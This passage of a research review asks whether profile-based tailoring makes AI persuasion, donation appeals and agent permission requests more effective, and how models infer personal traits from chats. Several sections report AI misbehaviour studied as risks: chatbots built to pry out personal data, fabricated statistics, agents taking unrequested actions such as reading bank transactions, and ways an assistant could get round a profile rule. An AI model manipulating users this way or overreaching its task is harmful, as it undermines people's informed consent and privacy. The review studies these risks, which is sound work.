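| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average the untailored messages did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.226). On China and NATO the tailored messages did significantly worse. How well tailoring appears to work also depends on the comparison. On NATO, tailored messages did almost 5 points better than wrongly tailored ones, which would have looked like a success in a design like that of the early studies by Matz and colleagues, but almost 3 points worse than the untailored message.

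More information didn't help either. Each additional attribute in the prompt added an estimated 0.13 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and messages built on nine attributes were about as persuasive as messages built on one.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer a few possible reasons why knowing more about someone would make a message worse. The best arguments for a policy may appeal to nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what people in a given group believe, or have reduced the group to its most common opinion, so that a message for a Democrat read as if it were written for a stereotype.

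In all of these cases, GPT-4 was instructed to use the attributes, whereas the formula for the gain assumes a system that is free to send everyone the plain message. The experiment therefore measures how well GPT-4 tailored messages when told to, which may understate how much the same facts would help a system that could ignore them when they weren't useful. Hackenburg and Margetts agree in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their result doesn't show personalization to be ineffective, and they repeat that it may be a lower bound. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Tappin and colleagues in which targeting by demographic and political attributes had a significant advantage, though it depended on the issue.

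Two other papers on written messages reported similar results. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two studies on controversial issues in the United States and found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Dalmiere and colleagues, cited above, had 835 people read texts on ten divisive political issues. GPT-4's texts, all tailored to the readers' profiles, changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. Tailoring therefore didn't guarantee persuasion, but its effect can't be isolated because the experiment had no untailored GPT-4 text.

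### Adding a profile to a conversation

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* later published. The figures here are from the preprint. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

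Hackenburg and colleagues tailored the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it to the model's prompt. Another was to fine-tune models (train them further) on earlier conversations labelled with the participants' attitudes, explanations and nine demographic and political facts. The most elaborate used a reward model, a second model trained to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. It received all the same information about the person and picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn.

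Tailoring moved opinion by an additional 0.43 percentage points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no tailoring method added more than 1 point in any experiment. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.34 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.29. Two releases of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.50 points in how far they moved opinion.

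The reward model is most relevant to the worry about systems that optimize for a yes. It was trained on conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, was given the participant's attitudes and demographics, and could pick a generic reply whenever it rated that reply highest. GPT-4 did not have that option when Hackenburg and Margetts told it to tailor its messages. Even with the reward model, the effect stayed below 1 percentage point. The reward model could only choose among replies that the chat model produced, so it could not invent an appeal perfectly suited to the participant. Still, this is the best evidence available that demographics and stated attitudes add little to the persuasiveness of a short political conversation.

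The untailored models in these experiments could still read everything the person typed. Someone arguing against a fuel tax might mention a long drive to work, and the model could build its next reply around that drive without a profile. The experiments therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation, not how persuasive a fully blind system would be. They suggest that the weakest form of the rule, which withholds only the stored profile, would make an assistant only slightly less persuasive in the middle of a chat. They don't show how much less persuasive a blind request would be, since it withholds the conversation too. Conversations did persuade people more than a single written message did, but that difference doesn't isolate the value of knowing the person, because a conversation also has room for more arguments.

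The 0.43 pp also can't be read directly as a gain from tailoring, because it is a shift on an opinion scale, while the gain is a rise in the share of people who agree. Suppose people agree whenever their willingness is above 50 on a 0–100 scale. If they are spread evenly over the scale and everyone moves up by 0.43 points, 0.43% of them switch to agreeing. If half of them are spread evenly between 45 and 55, about 2% switch. A small average shift could therefore matter more for a permission that many people are unsure about than for one where most have made up their minds.

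Timm and colleagues' own experiment was much smaller, with 33 people who each took part in six exchanges, but it suggests how tailoring can backfire. GPT-4o-mini moved 42.7% of participants towards its side in a plain debate and 34.0% when it also had their demographics and Big Five scores. The margins of error are about 17 points either way, so these figures don't establish which version was better. Timm and colleagues noticed that the personalized replies spent much of their length empathizing and restating the other side's opinion, which left less room for facts. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that replies packed with information were the most persuasive. Timm and colleagues' most successful version, at 51%, combined the profile with fabricated statistics and had several AI agents plan the reply together, so the result doesn't show how much the profile contributed.

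### Heart rate and pupils

The information discussed so far is the kind people put on a form. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested information that people don't knowingly communicate. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. Each participant had four conversations, two before the researchers revealed that the chatbot could receive these signals and two after. In each pair, the chatbot received the signals in only one conversation.

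Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole experiment, people also shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53%) and in 12 of 46 without them (26%). The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with a wide interval of 0.06 to 1.07.

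These numbers are striking for such a small study, but the two versions of the chatbot differed in more than the signals. The version that received them was also instructed to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt. The plain version had neither the signals nor the instructions. In a preliminary test, judges who compared replies spotted adaptation to emotion 99.6% of the time when the chatbot had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions, and 2.8% when it had only the signals. So the instructions alone produced little adaptation that the judges could detect. But the judges didn't assess how persuasive the replies were, and Wei and colleagues didn't check whether the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly.

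The transcripts suggest a more ordinary explanation, that people may have been responding to a chatbot that made more statements and asked fewer questions. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92% when it didn't. A company could give every user a chatbot with that style without measuring their heart rates, and barring the chatbot from using its model of a person wouldn't prevent this. Giving the chatbot a different participant's heart rate, with the same instructions, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

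After the disclosure, the advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but the effect on opinions did not clearly shrink. People may therefore rate a persuader as less persuasive when they know it is watching them, yet still be swayed by it. But the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could also have changed the ratings.

### The Reddit experiment and the meta-analysis

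An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich would have filled a gap, because it took place outside the laboratory. According to Ireri, in 2024 they had a language model infer the age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views of people posting on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. AI-written replies then used those guesses. In preliminary findings, the tailored replies were up to six times as persuasive as human ones.

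The forum's users didn't know they were subjects in an experiment. After a strong backlash, the researchers decided not to pursue publication, so the result never went through peer review. Even if the result is accurate, the comparison with human writers has the same flaw as the 81.2% figure. It combines the advantage of the AI with that of the profile, so the "six times" figure shouldn't count as evidence for the gain from tailoring.

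The available meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), pooled the results of seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. Hölbling and colleagues report that only one of the seven, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, used explicit personalization. This does not mean that hardly anyone had tested personalization, because the meta-analysis included only studies that compared AI with humans. It excluded studies that compare one AI message with another, which are needed to estimate how much personal information adds to a model's persuasiveness.

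### Why the results differ

The following table includes only comparisons between an AI that had the information and one that didn't. The third column lists what the AI without the information could still use.

| Experiment | Information supplied | What the untailored AI still had | Difference made by the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, Rome ad | One personality trait | Nothing about the person | +0.43 on a 7-point rating |
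| Matz and colleagues, sneaker ad | One personality trait | Nothing about the person | +0.17 on a 7-point rating, not significant |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Six demographic facts | The person's arguments in the debate | +48.7% in odds, not significant |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political attributes | Nothing about the person | −1.37 pp, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Attitudes, and in some versions demographics | The person's replies in the chat | +0.43 pp |
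| Timm and colleagues | Demographics and personality | The person's opinion and replies | −8.7 pp in the share who moved, not significant |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | The person's replies | +0.57 on a 7-point scale, with different instructions |

The clearest positive results involve personality or bodily signals, while demographic and political facts add little or nothing. This difference may be real, since it is hard to tell which argument will work on someone just from knowing that they are 45 and vote Labour, but a craving for novelty suggests how to describe a weekend in Rome to them. The product also matters, because a weekend in Rome can be about ruins, nightlife or sleeping late, and Matz and colleagues suggest that this leaves more room for meaningful tailoring than a pair of sneakers does.

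But the positive results also come from small experiments. With only a few dozen or a few hundred participants, an estimated effect must be large to be statistically significant, so significant results from small studies tend to overstate the true effect. The most precise estimate in the table is also one of the smallest. But it concerns politics, not ads, so sample size can't be the whole explanation.

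Hackenburg and Margetts found that a profile didn't make one-off messages more persuasive, even though the model had nothing else to go on. This makes it less likely that profiles add little in conversation simply because people reveal what matters as they talk. It suggests that the attributes were of little use, or that GPT-4 couldn't use them effectively. Results also depend on how persuasion is measured. Rating an ad as persuasive is easier than changing one's mind, and in the studies by Matz and colleagues, effects on ratings tended to be stronger than effects on what people said they would pay.

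### Months of history and stronger models

None of these experiments gave a model anything like the memory an assistant builds up when someone uses it every day. The audit by Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT's stored notes included a fear of failure and a reliance on ChatGPT's advice, neither of which a demographic questionnaire would cover. Nine attributes worked no better than one, which is a reason to doubt that more data always helps, but all nine were of the same broad kind.

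Both Salvi and colleagues and Matz and colleagues expect richer psychological information to produce stronger effects. One observation by Matz and colleagues counts slightly against this prediction. When they gave ChatGPT a whole personality profile, it wrote a sentence for each trait in turn, and the result was so artificial that they went back to using one trait. A better model might well combine the traits smoothly, and Timm and colleagues expect stronger models to get better at ignoring facts that don't help.

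An assistant could also have a record of which earlier requests a person approved, at what time of day, and after what kind of explanation. None of the experiments supplied such a record, which may be more useful than any description of the person's character because it shows directly what has worked on them before. The participants also had no history with the AI and usually spent only a few minutes with it, so the results leave out the effect of any trust that builds up over months.

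The choice of models also limits this evidence. The newest models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were among the most advanced in May 2025, and two experiments from 2026, by Wei and colleagues and by Dalmiere and colleagues, still used versions of GPT-4. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.59 percentage points more persuasion. This doesn't show that tailoring becomes more valuable, because a stronger model may improve tailored and untailored messages equally.

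Finally, a small average can hide a large effect on a few people. If tailoring moved one person in 20 by 8.6 points and left everyone else unchanged, the average would still be 0.43. Hackenburg and Margetts checked whether tailoring worked especially well on some groups. They found that people aged 46 and over were more persuaded by the tailored messages than younger people were, but found no differences by gender, education or political affiliation. These categories are too broad to show whether the people who moved most were those going through a divorce or afraid of running out of money.

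## How well do requests for money or permission work with and without personal information?

Giving consent is an action, and changes in opinion are a poor guide to how people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade 14,779 people to adopt an opinion, sign a real petition or give to charity. Conversations with the AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes and behavior were correlated. A profile that adds 0.43 points to a change in political opinion could therefore raise agreement to a request by more than that, or not at all.

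Researchers have tested AI requests for money, sales pitches, requests for personal details, and permission prompts. Most of these experiments compare an AI with a human or one kind of interface with another. Only the donation experiments described next vary how the request is tailored to the person and measure what people did with money.

### Appeals for the right reader and for the wrong one

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in the United States, with 658 and 642 people. Each participant received a $0.10 bonus and saw six short posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity. They could keep the money or divide it among the charities as they liked. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and humans wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one fitted the reader, and one fitted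 somebody else.

Caffier and colleagues sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and tailored posts to these groups rather than to individuals. An older, religious, right-leaning man, for example, would see one post written for people like him and another written for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion. GPT-4.5 received the same instructions for every post, except that the instructions for tailored posts also named the audience and asked for a tone and message to suit it.

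| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 posts against human posts, share of the bonus per post | 14.2% against 12.7% | 13.3% against 10.5% |
| Tailored posts against generic posts, share of the bonus per post | No significant difference | 13.7% against 11.1% |
| Tailored posts against wrongly tailored posts, share of donors' total giving | 3.8 pp more | 8.3 pp more |

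In the second experiment, tailored posts raised 23% more than generic ones, or about a quarter of a cent more per post. Among people who gave anything, the share of donations going to tailored posts was 7.2 percentage points higher than the share going to generic ones (interval 2.3 to 12.2). This difference is 0.13 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions.

Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better in the second experiment because of the human writers. The first experiment used 16 writers with training in behavioral science, who wrote for all sorts of groups. The second used 164 members of the public, who wrote for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes. However, GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, and in the second its tailored posts gained at least as much over its generic ones as the human writers' did. Comparing only GPT-4.5's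 tailored and generic posts gave P = 0.77 in the first experiment and P = 0.059 in the second. Better human writing can't explain why identical posts did better with a second group of people, but a small true effect plus chance would.

The experiment's layout also makes the result hard to apply to consent. All six posts appeared on one page and drew on the same ten cents, so a donor could give more to the tailored post by giving less to the generic one. Tailoring may have changed which charity got the money without making anyone more generous. A consent request usually appears alone, and the person only has to answer yes or no.

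Participants also rated how persuasive each post was on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, they gave GPT-4.5's generic posts 4.94 and its tailored posts 4.93, so any effect of tailoring on donations didn't show up in the ratings. Its wrongly tailored posts scored 4.55. Wrong tailoring lowered ratings more clearly than donations, since wrongly tailored posts in that experiment received 11.0% of the bonus, almost exactly what the generic ones did.

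Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to send a generic appeal if they aren't sure their data is right. The same advice would apply to a company whose assistant has an unreliable profile, such as one containing poorly supported guesses like those Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT's memory. But the experiment exaggerates the risk because it gave people posts written for someone nearly their opposite, whereas a typical profile mistake would be subtler. Profiles are also likely to improve.

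An earlier preprint by White and others reported that personalized conversations with a chatbot increased donations. According to Caffier and colleagues, though, the comparison group had unpersonalized conversations about an unrelated topic. The difference in donations between the groups therefore includes the effect of asking for money at all.

### Ten minutes with Claude and no profile

An experiment that apparently used no profile produced a much larger effect on giving. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) worked with a UK fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They assigned 2,888 people to a text chat with one of 18 canvassers from the firm, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI that discussed something neutral. Each person could then give any part of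 a £1 bonus to the charity.

Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus (interval 1.5 to 11.6), and Claude raised it by 21.3 points (16.6 to 26.0). Much of Claude's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 points higher with Claude than with the canvassers. This difference in share is more relevant to a request that people can only accept or refuse.

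Hackenburg and colleagues do not mention giving Claude a profile of each person in their methods. They asked people beforehand about their age, politics, support for the charity and willingness to donate, but the paper describes using the answers in the statistical analysis, not in Claude's prompt. Claude was instructed to use the same strategy with everyone, which was to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. It could still respond to whatever people typed during a conversation of about ten minutes, so the experiment corresponds only to the weakest form of the rule.

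The stakes were low, since the money was a gift from the researchers. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation on donations. That is less reassuring for permissions than for donations, because a permission can stay in force after the persuasion has worn off. Someone who agrees once to let an assistant read their messages may never revisit the setting.

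### How many claims can replace knowing the person

The same paper offers an explanation for the AI's advantage that does not involve personal information. The evidence comes from three other experiments, in which people discussed UK policy issues with an AI or a human persuader. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points and the AI models by nearly 14.

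The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave some participants a slower AI, which wrote messages of about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before sending each. Against debaters who had since received coaching, the unrestricted AI led by 4.1 percentage points, while the slowed AI had no lead (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

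They also counted checkable factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinion. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Slowing the AI lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much it taught them by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it made them feel understood fell by about 7.

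This is good evidence that the amount of information matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, because the restriction cut length and speed together and the analysis of claim counts is a correlation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and persuaded no better, which fits rather badly with the idea that more claims persuade people more. The explanation may also not carry over to donations, because Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had earlier found that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act politically.

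Hackenburg and colleagues list several reasons why more claims might persuade more. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include an argument that a particular person responds to, so making many arguments could substitute for knowing the person. Suppose each argument has a one-in-ten chance of moving a given person, independently of the others. A writer who knows the person well can make only the argument that works, but a writer who knows nothing about them still has a 72% chance of including at least one that works by making 12 arguments, and a 98% chance by making 37.

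If something like this is going on, an assistant that can argue at any length would still be very persuasive without the profile. The blind version of the bank request is six sentences long and makes no argument, and its brevity may protect the person more than the lack of a profile does. Accuracy matters too, because in the policy experiments inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong.

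The AI's advantage over humans was also similar for nearly everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues divided people by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, giving 49 overlapping groups. The AI was significantly ahead in 45 of them, by between 3.3 and 9.0 pp. Its lead was larger with people who initially disagreed and, to a lesser extent, with people who knew less about the issue. When one approach works on almost everybody, tailoring has less to add. But these results don't rule out a gain from tailoring, because the experiment never compared different approaches within each group.

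In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. But the persuaders chose their own strategies, so they may have turned to stories in the harder conversations.

### Chatbots that sell and chatbots that pry

Advertising chatbots can also influence people strongly without visibly relying on a profile of them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a randomly selected fifth of the products were sponsored, so people choosing by chance would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. About 22% chose one in an ordinary search that gave sponsored products better placement, about 27% with a chatbot that only listed them more prominently, and 61.2% with a chatbot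 that argued for them. Adding "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products lowered that last figure only to 55.5%.

These comparisons vary how the chatbot promotes a product and don't isolate the effect of what it knows about the buyer, but they give a sense of scale. Having the chatbot argue for a product instead of only listing it added about 34 percentage points, far more than any measured effect of tailoring on behavior. A rule that barred the assistant from using a profile, but let it recommend that the person say yes, would still allow this kind of influence.

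*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by language models with advertisements written by human experts. In the first study, the ads were tailored to particular personality traits, and 400 people with matching traits split almost evenly between the two, 51.1% to 48.9%. In the second, with 800 people, the ads were untailored and used general techniques such as scarcity or an appeal to authority, and people preferred the AI's 59.1% of the time. The two studies can't be compared directly because the second set of ads also had pictures, and neither study tested a tailored ad against a generic one.

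Chatbots can also put personalized ads in their answers. According to Meguellati and colleagues, a study by Tang and others found that people often didn't notice such ads unless the ads were disclosed, and that disclosure made people trust the chatbot less and find the ads more intrusive. People can trust a chatbot less without refusing what it offers, though, and most people who were warned in the product experiment still chose what the chatbot was promoting.

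An assistant that can't open a person's profile can still ask them questions. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots built to extract personal details. A chatbot that appealed to the user's own benefit got personal information from 39 of 40 people, and one that relied on social give-and-take got it from 40 of 43. People given an ordinary form were less likely to provide personal information, answered fewer questions, and gave less detailed replies.

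Giving out personal information is close to giving permission, so this experiment shows how much the way a chatbot asks can matter when it wants information it doesn't already have. It also shows how an assistant could get around a rule that withholds the saved profile but not the conversation. The assistant could ask a few friendly questions about money, then use the answers in its request to read the person's bank statements.

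### What people approve when an agent asks

No published experiment appears to have compared permission requests that an AI agent tailored to the person with requests it wrote without personal information. Existing experiments on permission prompts can only give baseline rates, which are useful because any effect of tailoring would come on top of them.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's recent bank transactions to help with the travel budget. Everyone saw the same plain description of each action, with no recommendation to approve it, so these were in effect blind requests.

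One group had to approve or deny every action. In another, a language model let some actions through and asked the user about the rest, including all seven that the user had not requested. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or accessing private information, and then saw prompts only for the kinds they had marked "ask". The table shows how often people who received a prompt approved it.

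| Unrequested action | User decided every action | Model let some through | User had chosen "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
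| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who decided on every action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the unrequested ones, so they did distinguish between the two. They spent less than eight seconds per decision on average. About a third of them let the assistant read bank transactions it didn't need, although nobody had tailored the request or argued for it. The group had 34 people, so the true rate could easily be 20% or 50%.

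The last column leaves out people whose rule already refused the action, which partly explains why its rates are so high. But even counting those refusals, the unrequested actions went ahead 60% of the time in the third group, compared with 40% in the first. Yan's adjusted estimate of the difference is 20.1 percentage points (interval 8.1 to 32.1). Both groups saw the same wording in the prompts, so changing how permissions were organized seems to have raised approval by about 20 points without using any information about the people. Some members of the third group joined later, outside the random assignment, but the result was similar without them. Yan can't say why people approved more after choosing to be asked. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

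Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants said which data they thought the assistant needed for a task, and then whether it could share each item with the tools involved. When a request included data that the task didn't need, people agreed to share it about 78% of the time if they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time if they recognized that it wasn't. Every request came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much.

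That gap of 40 points is larger than any effect of tailoring in the experiments on behavior. Some of it may arise because people who think an assistant needs something are also more trusting in general. Still, falsely claiming that the data is necessary would probably persuade many people, and the assistant could do so as easily in a blind request as in a tailored one. The action description therefore needs to be accurate about whether the task can go ahead without the data.

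Tailoring a request to the person makes little difference if they approve everything automatically or can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on a mode that approves everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For instance, approving a command to run a setup script authorizes whatever code the script contains.

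Researchers have begun to vary the content of permission prompts more systematically. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) collected 960 approval decisions from 80 volunteers, who used four interfaces that showed different amounts of evidence about what the agent had already done. Two of the interfaces gave the same facts and differed only in how they organized them. This experiment tested how to present evidence, but a similar design could keep the facts the same and vary whether the wording is tailored to the reader.

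Even if everyone receives the same blind text, a company could use predictions of people's decisions to choose whom to ask, and for which data. Wu and colleagues trained a system to predict people's permission decisions, so that an assistant could make routine ones for them. Without any record of a person's earlier decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time. Adding decisions from one to four earlier queries improved its accuracy by 10.8%, and the full system, which also learned from similar users, reached 85.1%. The system predicted decisions rather than influencing them, and it didn't learn which wording works on whom.

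## Can a language model be kept from inferring who it is talking to?

People reveal a lot about themselves through the topics they raise and the way they write, so an assistant without access to a person's profile may still work out much of what it contains. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her email her manager for sick leave. She hasn't described her job, her health or how she gets on with her manager, but a language model can make a plausible guess at all three. Monteiro and colleagues call such guesses inferences, and distinguish them from memories, which are facts the system has extracted from the user's own words. Even if a company deletes the memories, the system can make the inferences again whenever it reads the text.

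### Hook turns and anonymizers

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave the first broad demonstration that off-the-shelf language models can infer personal details from what someone writes. In one of their examples, someone complains online about a nasty intersection on their commute where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 concluded that the writer lives in Melbourne, because the city is known for hook turns.

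The main test used 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The researchers read the profiles and labelled up to eight attributes for each, then asked nine models to guess the attributes from the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and worst on education (67.8%) and income (62.5%).

These figures measure how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' own inferences, because nobody asked the Reddit users who they were. The test also included only the 1,066 labels the researchers were fairly sure of, out of a possible 4,160 (eight for each profile). It therefore shows that GPT-4 can find most of what an attentive human reader can find, not that it can tell the income of 62.5% of people. Staab and colleagues estimate that it does so at a hundredth of the cost and in a 240th of the time, which matters more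 for a company with millions of users than for someone curious about one person.

The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial anonymizer, which replaced places, names, organizations, dates, ages and sums of money with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high for text with the place names removed. The next table breaks down accuracy by how hard the researchers had found each attribute to infer.

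| Difficulty for a human reader | Original text | Anonymized text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The anonymizer worked best when the person had more or less stated the fact. It did less against clues such as local slang, which don't look like personal information. (The hardest level has at most 20 labels, so one or two guesses could account for its small drop.)

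### What real chat histories reveal

People write differently to a chatbot than to strangers on Reddit. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age bracket, gender and country. This test is stricter than the one on Reddit because the users themselves provided the correct answers.

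Zaman and Garimella removed every message that a language model had flagged as stating personal details such as the user's age, gender or religion. They gave the rest to Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download, and asked it to guess those kinds of details. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a classifier finds most members of a group and wrongly includes few others. The model scored 0.86 on country, 0.76 on gender and 0.51 on age bracket. Most of the information about gender and country was in the first 5% of a history, so showing the assistant only a short stretch of conversation wouldn't hide much.

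The score for country is the least surprising, because the filter looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity. A question about traffic in Lagos, or any question in Portuguese, could apparently get through. The score for gender is harder to dismiss, but it depends heavily on stereotypes. The model tended to guess that people who asked about technical topics were men, that people with technical skill were Westerners, and that people who wrote fluent English were Americans. It classified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as from another country, and it correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over.

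Such errors offer some protection against tailoring, but not a desirable kind. If the system mistakes a woman for a man, she still gets a request written for a particular type of person, and she is even less likely to guess why it reads as it does.

Personality seems harder to infer than gender or country. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected more than 62,000 ChatGPT chats from 668 people in the United States and the United Kingdom and trained a model to infer personality traits from them. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the model was up to 60% accurate for traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability. How much better that is than chance depends on how many levels each trait was divided into, since random guessing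 would be right 50% of the time with two equally common levels and 33% with three.

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, are more sceptical. They had three models guess people's personalities from 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences, then compared the guesses with questionnaire scores. They concluded that the models were still limited in inferring personality from natural speech. These models had no special training for the task, unlike the one trained by Cögendez and colleagues.

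The persuasion experiments make this mildly reassuring. Models infer demographic facts fairly well, but those facts added little or nothing to persuasion, and the few positive results came mostly from personality and bodily signals. A model can still find something useful in a chat without a personality score. The person in the bank example wrote that their ex always did the accounts, and a model could use that remark to press on a sore point without knowing how agreeable the person is.

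### What people expect, and how well they can hide

If people knew which remarks gave them away, they could protect themselves by leaving those out. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 adults in the United States could recognize such remarks. Each person read four short texts and judged which attributes each text revealed. A model could infer one of eight attributes from each text. People spotted the right attribute 48% of the time on average, against an expected 40% from random answers. They spotted location most often, at 67%, and occupation least often, at 21%. Only 8% of people got all four texts right.

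Wang and colleagues then told the participants which attribute could be inferred and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Their rewrites prevented a model from inferring the attribute in about 28% of cases. ChatGPT's rewrites, given the same task, worked in 50%. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal information, worked in 24% at best, though its makers designed it to remove explicit details, not to block inference.

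One text came from a taxi driver, who wrote that after turning 30, "folks respected me driving them around more". A participant changed this to say that people took the writer more seriously when given rides, which still suggests a driver. ChatGPT removed the mention of driving, and the inference failed. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least successful. Making a detail more general, removing it or adding ambiguity worked more often. For example, one participant hid a master's in business by changing "MBA" to "my degree".

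People would probably be worse at hiding an attribute in real conversations, because nobody tells them which one to hide. They also can't always be vague. Someone asking an assistant to sort out the bills after a divorce needs to mention the divorce to get useful help.

Monteiro and colleagues studied how people react to seeing the inferences by building a tool that drew them from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users. The participants rated 215 inferences and considered 77% accurate, although people may readily accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone. Most reactions were curious rather than distressed, and the average comfort rating was 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and comfort was lowest, averaging 1.7, for inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising. One woman exclaimed "Oh, my God, it knows" when the tool inferred that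 she might be socially isolated.

The same participants were more comfortable with the AI platform using the inferences to improve conversations (an average rating of 3.75) than with advertisers using them (2.58) or other companies' tools using them to personalize actions taken for the user (2.34). Monteiro and colleagues didn't ask about consent requests, which combine features of the first two uses. The user trusts the assistant that asks to read the bank statements as a conversation partner, but the company behind it may also benefit if the user agrees.

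### Reading and steering the user model
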